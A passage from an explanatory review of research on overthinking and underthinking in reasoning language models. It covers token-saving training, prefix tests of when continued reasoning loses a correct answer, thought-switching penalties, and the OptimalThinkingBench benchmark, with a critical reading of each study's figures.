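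The savings come from training a model on the search results. Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning with eight attempts at each problem, two of them from SAGE. The reward depended only on correctness, with no penalty for length. According to The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution*, the trained models used 44.1% fewer tokens on average and scored 2.1% higher.

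Those averages compare the trained models with the originals. Huang and colleagues also report a fairer comparison, with models that went through the same training with eight ordinary attempts. The table shows their results with GRPO, a common method for this kind of training.

| Model | Test set | Tokens: original → ordinary training → with SAGE | Accuracy (%): original → ordinary training → with SAGE |
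|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-7B | MATH500 | 3,871 → 3,219 → 2,141 | 91.6 → 92.0 → 93.0 |
| R1-Distill-7B | OlympiadBench | 7,839 → 5,498 → 4,435 | 39.8 → 41.2 → 41.8 |
| R1-Distill-7B | AIME 2024 | 11,305 → 8,424 → 6,422 | 51.9 → 52.5 → 55.3 |
| R1-Distill-7B | AIME 2025 | 12,540 → 10,123 → 6,583 | 37.1 → 38.4 → 38.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH500 | 5,640 → 4,470 → 3,015 | 94.4 → 93.6 → 95.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | OlympiadBench | 11,707 → 7,512 → 5,972 | 46.6 → 45.1 → 45.4 |
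| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 15,920 → 10,573 → 8,975 | 73.2 → 72.8 → 73.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 18,342 → 13,981 → 10,052 | 67.3 → 66.6 → 66.6 |

Ordinary training already shortened the responses considerably. The likely reason is that training attempts could be at most about 8,000 tokens long, so a model that needed more room earned nothing. SAGE shortened them further in every row and usually gave slightly better accuracy than ordinary training. For Qwen3-8B the result is better described as the same accuracy for about half the tokens. (The Decoder reports that one version halved its responses on AIME 2025 without losing accuracy, but its score went from 67.3% to 66.0%, which may be noise.)

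Training with SAGE also cut token use by a similar proportion in all eight rows, between 43% and 49% compared with the original models. Qwen3-8B used about three times as many tokens on AIME problems as on MATH500 both before and after training. So although the search affected easy and hard problems differently, training did not change how tokens were divided between them. Chen and colleagues' training on shortened responses had much the same limitation.

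Questions with a missing premise provide a different kind of evidence about stopping, because the sign that the model could stop is in the reasoning trace itself. For example, a user might ask how many rolls a baker made in a day if she made 40 in the morning and some more in the afternoon. The right response is a single sentence pointing out that the afternoon figure is missing. In the work that Hu and colleagues review, models often identify such a gap early but continue reasoning. A model that can identify a stopping point therefore may not stop there. Training may be part of the reason, since a model trained only on questions with checkable answers has little opportunity to learn to stop when a question cannot be answered.

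### When continuing does harm

*Thinking Past the Answer* distinguishes two kinds of overthinking that a count of surplus tokens does not separate. In both, the model continues after reaching the correct answer. It still ends with the correct answer in verbose overthinking, but ends with a wrong one in harmful overthinking.

To find out when a model first has the answer, the researchers test prefixes of its trace. After the model finishes its response, they split the trace at line breaks. At the end of each prefix, and also before any reasoning, they add the sentence "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and the start of an answer box, which the model fills in. A separate small model extracts the answer, and the researchers compare it with the answer key.

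Let *a*ᵢ be the forced answer after *i* lines, *N* the total number of lines and *y* the correct answer. The first correct prefix is the smallest *i* for which *a*ᵢ = *y*. A case is harmful if such an *i* exists but the answer after *N* lines is wrong, and the harm rate is the share of all questions where this happens. A model that always stopped at the first correct prefix would keep all of its correct answers and recover exactly the harmful cases:

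accuracy with ideal stopping = actual accuracy + harm rate

The "gain from stopping" and the harm rate are therefore the same number, so neither is independent evidence for the other. The table shows some of the results. The first five models are multimodal, meaning they can read images as well as text. The first column of figures gives the accuracy when the researchers made the models answer without reasoning.

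| Model | Test set | No reasoning (%) | Full trace (%) | Ideal stopping (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DualMind-VLM | AI2D (science diagrams) | 82.9 | 83.3 | 87.2 | 3.9 |
| MM-Eureka | VMCBench (images, multiple choice) | 75.8 | 76.4 | 86.0 | 9.6 |
| ThinkLite-VL | MathVista (mathematics with images) | 65.5 | 70.4 | 81.4 | 11.0 |
| VL-Rethinker | MMStar (images, multiple choice) | 62.7 | 63.0 | 76.7 | 13.7 |
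| R1-VL | MathVerse (mathematics with diagrams) | 26.2 | 52.8 | 68.5 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3 | GPQA | 37.0 | 55.8 | 77.9 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3 | AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 58.3 | 91.7 | 33.3 |
| InternS1 | GPQA | 37.3 | 64.4 | 84.7 | 20.3 |
| InternS1 | AIME 2025 | 11.1 | 38.9 | 72.2 | 33.3 |

Across the multimodal models and tests, the average gain was nearly 10 points. The study's abstract gives the largest gain as 21%, but its results include one of 23.3 points, for R1-VL on MathVision, another test of mathematics with images. The first correct prefix often came early. Qwen3's traces on AIME 2025 averaged 372.5 lines, and the correct answer was available after an average of 29.9. On several of the image tests, it was usually available before the model had written anything.

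On MMStar, VL-Rethinker's full reasoning trace raises accuracy by only 0.3 points over answering without reasoning, but stopping at the ideal point would add another 13.7 points. The model apparently loses about as many correct answers by reasoning as it gains.

### How much of the gain is real?

No deployed model could get these gains this way, because stopping at the first correct prefix requires the answer key. If a model's forced answers are B, C, B and D, and C is correct, someone with the key can pick out C even though it appears only once, but the model cannot identify it as the answer to keep.

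The method also counts lucky guesses. Suppose a model guesses at random among four options, independently at each of five points in its trace. It has a 25% chance of ending on the right option, but a 76% chance (1 − 0.75⁵) of choosing it at least once. Ideal stopping would then show a gain of 51 points, even though the model never knew the answer. Real traces are less extreme, because the forced answer usually stays the same from one line to the next. But Qwen3's traces on GPQA average more than a hundred lines, and in a trace that long, a model that keeps changing its answer has many chances to pick the right option by luck.

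*Thinking Past the Answer* offers two pieces of evidence that lucky guesses are not the main reason models reach a correct answer and then lose it. The first is a difference between question formats. Among questions where the model had the correct answer at some point, it ended with a wrong one in 11% of multiple-choice cases and 24% of free-form cases. If luck were the main cause, the multiple-choice rate should be higher, because a random answer is more likely to be correct when there are only a few options. The researchers suggest that a fixed list of options keeps the model from drifting, while a free-form question leaves more room for reinterpretation.

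This is a reasonable argument, but the comparison pools different questions from different tests. Free-form questions may be harder or have longer traces, and each additional line gives the model another chance to reach the correct answer and then abandon it. A better test would give the same model the same questions with and without answer options.

The other piece of evidence comes from a check on the method, in which the researchers ran VL-Rethinker on MathVision and varied the random seed, the wording of the forced-answer sentence and the model that extracts the answer. Questions that needed a long prefix in one condition also tended to need one in the others, which would not happen if every early hit were an accident. However, some of this agreement is easy to achieve, because luck matters only for questions of intermediate difficulty. Questions that the model can answer immediately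 should get a short prefix length every time. Questions that are far too hard should get the maximum length every time, because the researchers assign it to traces that never reach the answer.

Luck probably explains least on AIME, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Even there, a forced answer can be a number the model had only mentioned as a possibility. A gain of 33 points on 30 problems is also a rough estimate. The harm rates are best read as upper limits. Some harm is real, since the researchers found traces where a sound solution gave way to a bad one, but the share of such cases is uncertain.

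### What goes wrong, and why early stopping does not fix it

To see how models lose correct answers, the researchers used another model, Qwen3.6-35B, to compare 4,842 harmful traces from the multimodal tests with the same traces up to their last correct prefix. It classified each new error as a misread image, a miscalculation or bad reasoning. Miscalculation was not the most common type for any of the 30 combinations of model and test, and it often made up less than 10% of errors. Bad reasoning was the most common type for every model on MathVerse, while misread images were the most common for most models on MMStar.

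In two examples, the model's error came from reconsidering a correct answer rather than from a slip in a long calculation. One model correctly counted six missing bricks, then wrongly wrote that two were missing on the right-hand side and changed its answer to five. Another was asked which animal in a food web would decrease if the gulls disappeared. It correctly answered krill but later switched to herring, even though, by its own explanation, herring would increase.

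A practical stopping rule cannot use the answer key, so the researchers tried one that ends the trace once the forced answer has stayed the same for a set number of steps.

| Rule | Accuracy (%) | Lines per trace | Reported harm rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to the natural end | 66.5 | 17.2 | 10.1 |
| Stop after 5 unchanged steps | 64.3 | 8.9 | 18.4 |
| Stop after 2 unchanged steps | 63.2 | 5.1 | 14.1 |

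The early-stopping rule removed at least half of the text and lowered accuracy by two to three points. *Thinking Past the Answer* concludes that early stopping deals with verbose overthinking but not with harmful overthinking, which became more frequent.

The claimed increase in harm rate is hard to reconcile with the study's definitions. Cutting a trace short cannot give it a correct prefix that the full trace lacked, so the sum of accuracy and harm rate should never rise. With the five-step rule, it rises from 76.6% to 82.7%. The researchers may have generated new traces for this test or calculated the rates on a different basis. The fall in accuracy is sounder evidence, because accuracy would have risen if the rule had removed many harmful cases without doing damage elsewhere. A stable answer may be wrong, and stopping on it prevents the model from correcting it later. This fits the results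 on the date questions in the previous section, where stopping after two agreeing checks helped the model that tended to discard correct answers and hurt the one that found them late.

The study also compares two models with nearly equal accuracy. VL-Rethinker's training encourages it to think, while DualMind-VLM's training teaches it to choose whether to reason at all. DualMind-VLM wrote less than half as much (11.2 lines compared with 23.4) and had a lower harm rate (8.6% compared with 11.1%). The researchers stress that 8.6% is still substantial. But it is more than a fifth lower than VL-Rethinker's rate, which suggests that length and harm may be related, though the two models differ in other ways.

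### Repeated attempts at one question

Prefix tests follow a single trace, whereas Su and colleagues compared ten complete responses to each question and found that accuracy tended to rise with length and then fall. They used R1-Distill-1.5B and DeepScaleR, two of the models that Huang and colleagues later tested.

Comparing responses to the same question matters because hard questions tend to produce both long responses and wrong answers. Suppose a model answers an easy question in about 500 tokens and is right 95% of the time. On a hard question, it is right in 20% of its 4,000-token attempts and 40% of its 6,000-token attempts. Across both questions, the long responses are much less accurate than the short ones, which makes length look harmful. Yet the longer attempts at the hard question are twice as likely to be right, and length hardly varies on the easy one.

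Su and colleagues found that, across different questions, wrong responses were longer than correct ones for both models on both test sets. On MATH, wrong responses averaged more than 6,000 tokens and correct ones fewer than 3,000. The result was less dramatic when they compared the ten responses to each question. R1-Distill was most accurate in its second-shortest responses on MATH and its fourth-shortest on GSM8K. DeepScaleR was most accurate in its shortest responses on MATH and its second-shortest on GSM8K. For each model on each test set, the shortest of the ten responses was already correct for more than 60% of the questions.

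The 8,000-token limit also affects this comparison. The longest of ten responses is the most likely to hit the limit, and a truncated response usually counts as wrong even if its reasoning is good. Su and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why accuracy drops among the longest responses. It matters most on MATH, where many of the wrong responses must have been close to the limit. The cleanest result is R1-Distill on GSM8K, where the limit can have had little effect because wrong responses averaged only 842 tokens and correct ones 667. Accuracy there still rose and then fell as responses got longer.

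Huang and colleagues cite two other comparisons of responses to the same question. In one, the shortest responses from QwQ-32B were 2 percentage points more accurate than randomly chosen ones and used 31% fewer tokens. The other used AIME 2025 problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. On 72% of these problems, the longer responses were more likely to be wrong.

Even with the question held fixed, such comparisons do not prove that length causes errors, because the lengths were not assigned at random. An early mistake may itself make a response long if the model keeps running into contradictions. *Thinking Past the Answer* avoids this problem by cutting a single trace at different points, so that everything before the cut stays the same, but it relies on the answer key. The two designs have different flaws and similar results, which makes it more plausible that continuing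 does some harm.

### Adjusting to difficulty on easy and hard questions

Su and colleagues also tested whether the models write more when a question is harder, using their labels of easy (all ten responses correct) and hard (none correct). A question that both models find easy is probably easier than one that only one of them finds easy, so a model that adjusts its effort should write more on the second. It should also write more on a question that is hard for both models than on one that is hard only for the other model, because the first is probably harder.

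| Model | Test set | Easy for both | Easy for this model only | Hard for both | Hard for the other model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | GSM8K | 1,015 | 1,349 | 2,752 | 3,077* |
| DeepScaleR | MATH | 1,691 | 2,833 | 5,846 | 6,646 |
| R1-Distill | GSM8K | 597 | 556* | 1,253 | 1,492* |
| R1-Distill | MATH | 2,323 | 3,126 | 6,500 | 5,412 |

The figures are average tokens per response, and an asterisk marks a difference from the "both" column that was not statistically significant. On easy questions, the expected pattern appears in three of the four rows. On hard questions, it appears only for R1-Distill on MATH, while DeepScaleR's figures on the same set differ significantly in the opposite direction. The models therefore adjust their response length more reliably among questions they can solve. The results on hard questions are difficult to interpret because of the token limit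 and the possibility that a model stops early on problems it cannot solve, both discussed earlier.

A model can adjust its response length in the right direction and still write more than it needs to. Su and colleagues tested this by training the models to prefer the shorter of two sampled responses, without checking whether either was correct. Average length fell by 30% to 60%, and accuracy fluctuated without a large decline. Most of the reduction came from wrong responses, which were longer to begin with, but correct responses also became 10% to 25% shorter, so at least that much of a typical correct response was probably unnecessary.

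### Two proposed causes of the decline

Su and colleagues conjecture that accuracy falls with length because errors accumulate. If every step has a probability *e* of introducing a mistake that the model never repairs, the probability that *n* steps are all sound is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, this is 37% after 100 steps and 5% after 300. Very short responses fail because they leave out steps that the question needs. Together, the two effects would make accuracy rise and then fall as responses get longer. However, the calculation assumes that mistakes are permanent, and reasoning models sometimes correct themselves. It also assumes that every step has to be sound, but a bad check made after reaching a correct answer does harm only if the model abandons the answer because of it, as happened with the bricks and the herring.

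The other proposed cause is limited attention. A language model draws on earlier text through a mechanism called attention, which weights each earlier token when the model produces the next one. As the trace grows, the question and the sound early steps compete for weight with more and more other text, including abandoned ideas. The model may then lose track of a condition or treat a passing guess as an established fact. The misread images in the harmful traces would fit this explanation, but also a simple tendency to reconsider too often. None of the experiments above measured attention, so they cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

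## The thought-switching study: abandoning a promising line on hard problems

In January 2025, a month after the "2 plus 3" study of easy arithmetic, much the same team studied hard problems. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang and colleagues argue that reasoning models often fail on these problems because they drop good ideas before working them out.

The main models were again QwQ and DeepSeek-R1. The test sets were AIME24, the 134 hardest problems in MATH500 (level 5), and GPQA Diamond, a selection of 198 graduate-level science questions. A preview version of R1 was tested only on the mathematics problems because its web interface allowed just 50 messages a day.

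### Counting the switches

To divide responses into thoughts, the researchers read QwQ's responses and collected expressions that signal a change of approach, such as "alternatively". They then used Llama-3.3-70B to find these expressions in every response and classify each one as a real change or only a habit of style. Each real change marks the start of a new thought.

The number of thoughts rose with difficulty across the five levels of MATH500. Using the same two models, Chen and colleagues had found that the number of solutions mostly falls as difficulty rises. They counted an attempt as a solution only if it contained an answer, which a thought doesn't need. Together, the two counts suggest that the models start more approaches on harder problems but finish fewer.

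On AIME24, wrong responses used 225% more tokens than correct ones and switched thoughts 418% more times, so their average thought was more than a third shorter. Two conventional models wrote about as much when they were wrong as when they were right.

As with other comparisons across different problems, difficulty alone could produce this gap, since the models switch more on harder problems anyway.

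### Abandoned ideas, or no ideas?

A model might switch thoughts often because it abandons promising ones, or because it never finds one. To distinguish these explanations, Wang and colleagues tested whether each thought in a wrong response could have led to the correct answer.

Two judge models, R1-Distill-Llama-70B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, received the problem, the thought and the correct answer. The prompt instructed them to check the thought and, if it could lead to the answer, to carry it through. Each judge then rated its confidence on a scale up to 2, and the thought counted as correct if either judge gave a 2.

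By this test, more than 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct thought, and correct thoughts were especially common near the beginning. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models often start with a workable approach and then abandon it.

The researchers checked the judges on the final thoughts of QwQ's responses to 90 AIME problems. The judges accepted 29 of the 35 correct thoughts (82.9%) and rejected 45 of the 55 incorrect ones (81.8%). This accuracy is reasonable for a single thought, but the 70% figure depends on whether *any* thought in a response passes, and the judges have more chances to make a mistake when a response contains many thoughts.

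Suppose a response has *n* thoughts, none of which could lead to the correct answer, and the judges wrongly accept each one with probability 10/55, or 18%, independently of the others. The chance that they accept at least one is 1 − 0.818ⁿ, which is 70% for six thoughts and 96% for sixteen. QwQ's responses on AIME24 contain about 16 switching words on average, and its wrong responses presumably contain more. With sixteen thoughts, an error rate of 7% would be enough to produce the 70% figure even if none of the thoughts could lead to the correct answer.

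The error rate on abandoned thoughts is probably below 18%, or the errors cluster on certain problems. Otherwise, nearly every long wrong response would have contained an accepted thought. Nobody measured this rate, though, as the 90 test cases were all final thoughts, and an unfinished thought from the middle of a trace may be harder to judge.

Showing the judges the answer helps them reject a thought that has already gone wrong, but it also lets them fill in missing steps by working toward a known result. One of the judges, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, is also better at math than QwQ, scoring 61.4% on AIME24 without help compared with QwQ's 38.3%. A "correct" thought is therefore one that a stronger model can complete when given the answer. QwQ might have failed to complete the same thought even if it had continued it.

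### The underthinking score

Wang and colleagues measure the waste with an underthinking score, which works like outcome efficiency in reverse and covers only wrong responses:

underthinking score = (1/*N*) Σ (1 − *C*ᵢ / *T*ᵢ)

*N* is the number of wrong responses, *T*ᵢ is the total number of tokens in response *i*, and *C*ᵢ is the number of tokens up to the end of the first correct thought. If a response has no correct thought, *C*ᵢ equals *T*ᵢ and the response contributes zero.

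In the study's main example, QwQ is given a problem with two equations. Its first thought is that they resemble ellipses centered at (0, 0) and (20, 11), and that setting the two expressions equal would give their common points. QwQ leaves this thought after 411 tokens, goes through 24 more thoughts, and ends with a guess after 7,681 tokens in total. The response's score is 1 − 411/7,681 = 0.946, meaning that nearly 95% of the text came after an idea that the judges considered sufficient.

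The table gives the scores as percentages. The number of wrong responses follows from the accuracy and the size of each test set. The last column is the score times the failure rate, or the average score over all responses when correct ones count as zero.

| Test set | Model | Accuracy (%) | Wrong responses | Underthinking score | Averaged over all responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 level 5 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 84.3 | 21 | 58.2 | 9.1 |
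| MATH500 level 5 | DeepSeek-R1-Preview | 83.6 | 22 | 61.5 | 10.1 |
| MATH500 level 5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 92.5 | 10 | 65.4 | 4.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | QwQ-32B-Preview | 59.6 | 80 | 48.3 | 19.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | DeepSeek-R1 | 73.2 | 53 | 58.8 | 15.7 |
| AIME24 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 46.7 | 16 | 65.0 | 34.7 |
| AIME24 | DeepSeek-R1-Preview | 46.7 | 16 | 75.7 | 40.4 |
| AIME24 | DeepSeek-R1 | 73.3 | 8 | 37.0 | 9.9 |

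R1 is more accurate than QwQ on all three sets but has a worse score on two of them. Wang and colleagues suggest that R1 may produce longer and less effective reasoning when it is uncertain, but the way the score is calculated could also explain this result.

Each model's score covers only the problems it got wrong. R1's score on MATH500 is based on ten responses, probably to problems harder than most of the 21 that QwQ missed. A response without a correct thought contributes zero, so a model can get a low score by never having one. A stronger model is more likely to have had a correct thought even when it fails, which raises its score. The score also rises with the length of the response when the correct thought comes at the same point. If two models have a correct thought at token 500 and both fail, the one that stops at 2,000 tokens scores 0.75 and the one that continues to 10,000 scores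 0.95.

R1 does better than QwQ on every set when the results are averaged over all responses. On two sets, R1 wastes more of each failed response than QwQ does, but it fails much less often.

### Penalizing the switch

If premature switching causes failures, then preventing it should raise accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested this with a thought switching penalty, which they call TIP. Before a model picks its next token, it gives every possible token *v* a score *z*(*v*), called a logit, and the probability of the token is exp *z*(*v*) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. The penalty lowers the logits of switching words near the beginning of a thought:

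*ẑ*(*v*) = *z*(*v*) − *α* if *v* is a switching word and *t* < *Ψ* + *β*

*ẑ*(*v*) = *z*(*v*) otherwise

Here *t* is the current position and *Ψ* is the position where the current thought began. The parameter *α* sets the strength of the penalty, and *β* sets how many tokens it lasts after a thought begins. The researchers chose *α* = 3 and *β* = 600. Subtracting 3 from a word's logit divides its odds by about 20, so a switching word with a probability of 30% falls to about 2%.

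They chose these values by testing 20 combinations with QwQ on the 60 problems of AIME 2022 and 2023. Accuracy ranged from 35.2% to 39.8%, with no clear pattern. With *α* = 3, for example, it was 35.2%, 39.3%, 38.5%, 39.8% and 37.1% as *β* rose from 300 to 700. Differences of two or three points may therefore be noise.

The main results average 32 responses to each problem.

| Model | Test set | Accuracy (%) | Switching words per response | Change in switching words |
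|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | MATH500 level 5 | 83.1 → 83.7 | 12.6 → 5.7 | −55% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | GPQA Diamond | 57.6 → 59.1 | 21.1 → 7.3 | −65% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | AIME24 | 38.3 → 44.1 | 16.1 → 13.9 | −14% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | AIME24 | 61.4 → 64.1 | 8.2 → 4.5 | −45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME24 | 73.8 → 74.8 | 13.8 → 5.7 | −59% |

Accuracy rose in every row, which is some evidence that the models switch too early. (The Decoder, citing early figures, gives a larger gain on MATH500, from 82.8% to 84.3%.) But larger reductions in switching did not consistently bring larger gains. QwQ gained 5.8 points on AIME24, where its use of switching words fell by only a seventh, and 1.5 points on GPQA, where it fell by two thirds. If switching were a major cause of failure, accuracy should have risen more on GPQA than on AIME24.

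The gains are also small compared with the supposed problem. QwQ fails on about 42% of its GPQA attempts. If most of these failures contained an idea it could have completed, removing two thirds of the switching words should have recovered more than 1.5 points.

The underthinking scores also fell, but mainly because there were fewer wrong responses. On AIME24, QwQ's score averaged over all responses fell from 40.6 to 35.8. Dividing by the failure rate gives the score within wrong responses, which fell only from about 66 to 64, so QwQ still wasted nearly as much of its text when it failed.

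On AIME24, the penalty also raised the share of problems that QwQ solved at least once in 16 attempts, from 62.7% to 74.0%. The penalty therefore seems to have helped QwQ solve some problems that it couldn't solve before. R1's share stayed at 89.8%.

Wang and colleagues also prompted R1 to complete every idea and not give up halfway. Its accuracy fell slightly, to 72.4%, and it still used 12.0 switching words per response. Choosing the shortest of eight responses worked much better than either method, raising R1's accuracy from 73.7% to 82.6%, though it required eight times as many attempts.

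The small gains are inconclusive because the penalty is crude. It discourages leaving a dead end as much as leaving a good idea, so its benefits and harms may partly cancel out. It also applies only to a list of words, and a model can change its approach without using any of them.

### Persisting only with good ideas

Later methods try to prevent only the bad switches. *SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a process reward model, a separate model that scores reasoning steps. When the main model writes a switching word, the reward model scores the thought just abandoned. If the score is above 0.7, the system deletes the switch, inserts a sentence saying the idea is promising and requesting deeper work on it, and lets the main model continue. It does this at most three times per problem.

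With R1-Distill-1.5B, accuracy on AIME24 rose from 28.9% to 40.0%, compared with 31.3% for Wang and colleagues' penalty. On AIME 2025, selective intervention raised accuracy from 20.0% to 36.7%, while intervening at the first switches, regardless of their scores, lowered it to 18.9%. This would be strong evidence that persistence helps when the idea is good.

The gains depend on the exact threshold, however. The 1.5B model scored 40.0% on AIME24 at a threshold of 0.70, but only 30.0% at 0.68, 0.69 and 0.71. QwQ-32B, a later model than QwQ-32B-Preview, rose from 79.5% without intervention to 86.7% at 0.70, but fell to 73.3% at each of the other three thresholds. It is hard to see why such a small change in the threshold would matter so much. Zhang and colleagues describe their results as averages over 32 responses, yet every SmartSwitch score in this test equals a whole number of problems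 out of 30, which would rarely happen with such averages. The figures look more like results from single runs, with the best threshold picked afterwards.

*SteadyThought*, from October 2026, provides a more careful test. It accepts that some switching is necessary and tries to train models to tell when to persist. The training data come from each model's own responses to olympiad-level problems:

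1. The researchers divide each response into thoughts. They place a boundary where a new paragraph begins with a phrase such as "another approach", or where the model is unusually uncertain about the next token on both sides of a paragraph break.
2. They give the model the question and one of its thoughts, and make it continue while almost forbidding words that tend to start a switch. If it reaches the correct answer, the thought counts as promising.
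3. They pair this direct continuation with what the model originally wrote after the same thought, and train the model to prefer the direct one. As in SimPO, the method corrects for length, so the shorter text does not win merely by being short.

The second step fixes the main weakness in Wang and colleagues' test by requiring the model that had the idea to complete it without seeing the answer. Depending on the model, between 11.6% and 13.8% of thoughts passed this test and became training pairs. The true share of promising thoughts is somewhat higher, because the researchers also removed pairs that were too long. Even so, most abandoned thoughts seem to be ones the models could not easily have finished.

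The table shows accuracy on AIME24, averaged over eight runs. The "No 'wait'" method almost completely suppresses words that signal reconsideration, and "Penalty" is a new test of TIP.

| Model | Unchanged (%) | No "wait" (%) | Penalty (%) | *SteadyThought* (%) | Tokens: unchanged → *SteadyThought* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 27.5 | 22.1 | 30.4 | 30.8 | 11,273 → 7,577 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.1 | 55.8 | 58.3 | 64.6 | 10,895 → 7,640 |
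| R1-Distill-14B | 60.4 | 49.2 | 62.5 | 64.6 | 8,974 → 7,535 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | 67.5 | 67.5 | 73.8 | 10,087 → 8,225 |

Suppressing reconsideration lowered the scores of three of the four models by 5 to 11 points, which is good evidence that some reconsideration helps them. The penalty helped two models a little, hurt one, and had almost no effect on the largest. *SteadyThought* was the best method for every model and shortened responses by 16% to 33%.

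Across four test sets, including one on programming, the trained models used 19% to 35% fewer tokens on average, and their accuracy rose by 1.9 to 4.0 points. The largest saving was 63.8%, for Qwen3-8B on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Its accuracy there barely changed, from 95.6% to 95.7%, so the model had mostly been overthinking. In the second step, the researchers forbade words such as "check", "verify" and "maybe", so the training discourages checking as well as switching.

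The study's own example has a similar difficulty, because the model's original fault was at least partly a failure to stop. Qwen3-8B had to find three coefficients of a polynomial. Before training, it had the right values early in the trace but kept testing them by other methods until it ran out of tokens during its eleventh thought. After training, it answered correctly in four thoughts.

The token limit also makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret. *SteadyThought* cut off every response at 14,336 tokens, and the unchanged models averaged about 10,000 on AIME24, so many of their attempts must have ended without an answer. When Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B 32,768 tokens, it scored 73.2% on the same problems, well above the 64.6% it reached in *SteadyThought* after training. Some of the gain from training probably comes from finishing within the limit. Finishing sooner is useful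 when tokens are limited, but it does not show that persistence improves the reasoning itself.

A model that has learned to persist with a line of reasoning might also persist with a wrong one. To check, the researchers collected responses whose first thought another model had judged wrong, and had the models continue from that thought. After training, R1-Distill-1.5B recovered in 20.3% of cases, up from 13.2%, and Qwen3-8B in 26.6%, up from 23.5%. Both also wrote about 30% less. The training therefore did not make the models more likely to stick with a wrong idea, though shorter responses under a token limit could again explain part of the improvement.

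### Does switching cause errors or follow from difficulty?

Difficulty causes some of the extra exploration. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examines Huginn, a model that passes its internal state through the same layers many times instead of writing a trace. The researchers tracked which multiple-choice answer Huginn favored after each pass. When they made the questions easier by replacing the plausible wrong options with unrelated ones, the exploration phase became 54% shorter. Huginn abandoned a leading answer in 32% of cases, usually the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, and this raised accuracy by 34%. These changes of answer are not the same as switches in a written trace, but they show that switching can be a sensible response to a plausible wrong answer.

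It is easiest to tell whether an abandoned idea was any good in puzzles, where a program can check if a solution is still reachable. *ARBOR* does this for Qwen3-8B on logic grids, planning tasks and the 24 Game, in which the player combines numbers to make 24. Half of the steps flagged as underthinking by their switching words left a branch that could no longer lead to a solution. On these puzzles, penalizing the words would therefore block justified switches as often as premature ones.

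*ARBOR* then examines how much harm the premature switches do. Among traces of the same length on the same task, the odds of a wrong answer were only 1.07 times as high when the model had abandoned a viable branch, compared with 2.9 times as high when it had derived something that did not follow from its earlier results. The longer search typically took up about a fifth of the trace.

This is the most direct evidence against Wang and colleagues' explanation, but it has limits. Comparing traces of equal length misses any harm that switching does by making traces longer. The human annotators confirmed only 32% of the steps that *ARBOR* flagged as underthinking, even though they could see the history of the branch. A puzzle also offers many routes to the answer, so abandoning one may matter less than abandoning the key idea in an olympiad problem.

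In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) found evidence that unsuccessful attempts do harm. To control for question difficulty, they compared responses to the same question, collecting 16 traces per question from each of ten models on competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to turn each trace into a graph of steps and mark the failed or abandoned ones. For all ten models, traces with a larger share of these steps were less likely to be correct, and this share predicted accuracy more consistently than length did.

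To test for cause and effect, the researchers cut off incorrect traces after a failed branch. They then had the model continue eight times, with the branch left in the text, removed, or replaced by a short summary.

| Model | Failed branch edited | Branch kept (%) | Branch removed (%) | Branch summarized (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | first | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | last | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
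| GPT-oss-120B | first | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| GPT-oss-120B | last | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Removing a failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points, so failed attempts seem to influence what the model writes after abandoning them. The estimate applies only to traces that ended in a wrong answer. In a successful trace, a failed attempt may have helped by ruling something out.

Feng and colleagues' result supports the view that failed branches cause errors, but not the view that persistence would prevent them. The harm came from text that stayed in the trace after the model had moved on, and working longer on a bad idea would add more of it. For R1, replacing a failed branch with a short summary worked nearly as well as deleting it, which suggests that the trace can safely include a note that an approach failed, as long as it leaves out the full attempt.

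A sensible policy on switching would depend on what the model has learned so far. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) argues formally that a switch is valuable when a failure provides information about which approach to drop. Suppose approach A has a 60% chance of being workable, approach B has a 50% chance, and an attempt at a workable approach succeeds half the time. The model should give A a proper try first. If that attempt fails, the chance that A is workable drops to 0.3/0.7, or 43%, and B becomes the better choice for the next attempt.

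The timing of switches in real traces roughly fits this. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026), which mainly studies Qwen3-8B on AIME problems, found that early, isolated corrections were often compatible with a right answer, while later clusters of backtracking tended to accompany wrong ones. The clusters could have caused the wrong answers or been a sign that the model's reasoning had already gone wrong.

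The value of reconsidering also depends on the task. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) describes models whose style of reasoning depends heavily on the first word of the trace. Starting with "Okay" or "Alright" consistently led to backtracking and much longer responses, and improved results on mathematics tests. On other tasks, backtracking lowered accuracy on factual questions but raised it on arithmetic with altered rules. By default, the models backtracked too much on the factual questions and too little on the altered arithmetic.

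## OptimalThinkingBench: scoring both faults together

In August 2025, Aggarwal and colleagues at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University published OptimalThinkingBench, later revised, to score overthinking and underthinking together. If the two were tested separately, a model could do well on the overthinking test by never reasoning, and perhaps on the underthinking test by always reasoning at length. Half of the benchmark is questions so easy that a model should need almost no reasoning, and the other half is puzzles that models rarely solve without it. "Underthinking" here means too little effort, not the early abandonment that the underthinking score measures.

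### Easy questions and hard puzzles

The easy half has 1,440 questions from 72 subjects, including law, astronomy, textile engineering and veterinary medicine. Each subject has 20 questions, five for each type of answer: a number, a choice from a list, a short phrase and a paragraph. One question is how long a 1-meter steel rod is in centimeters.

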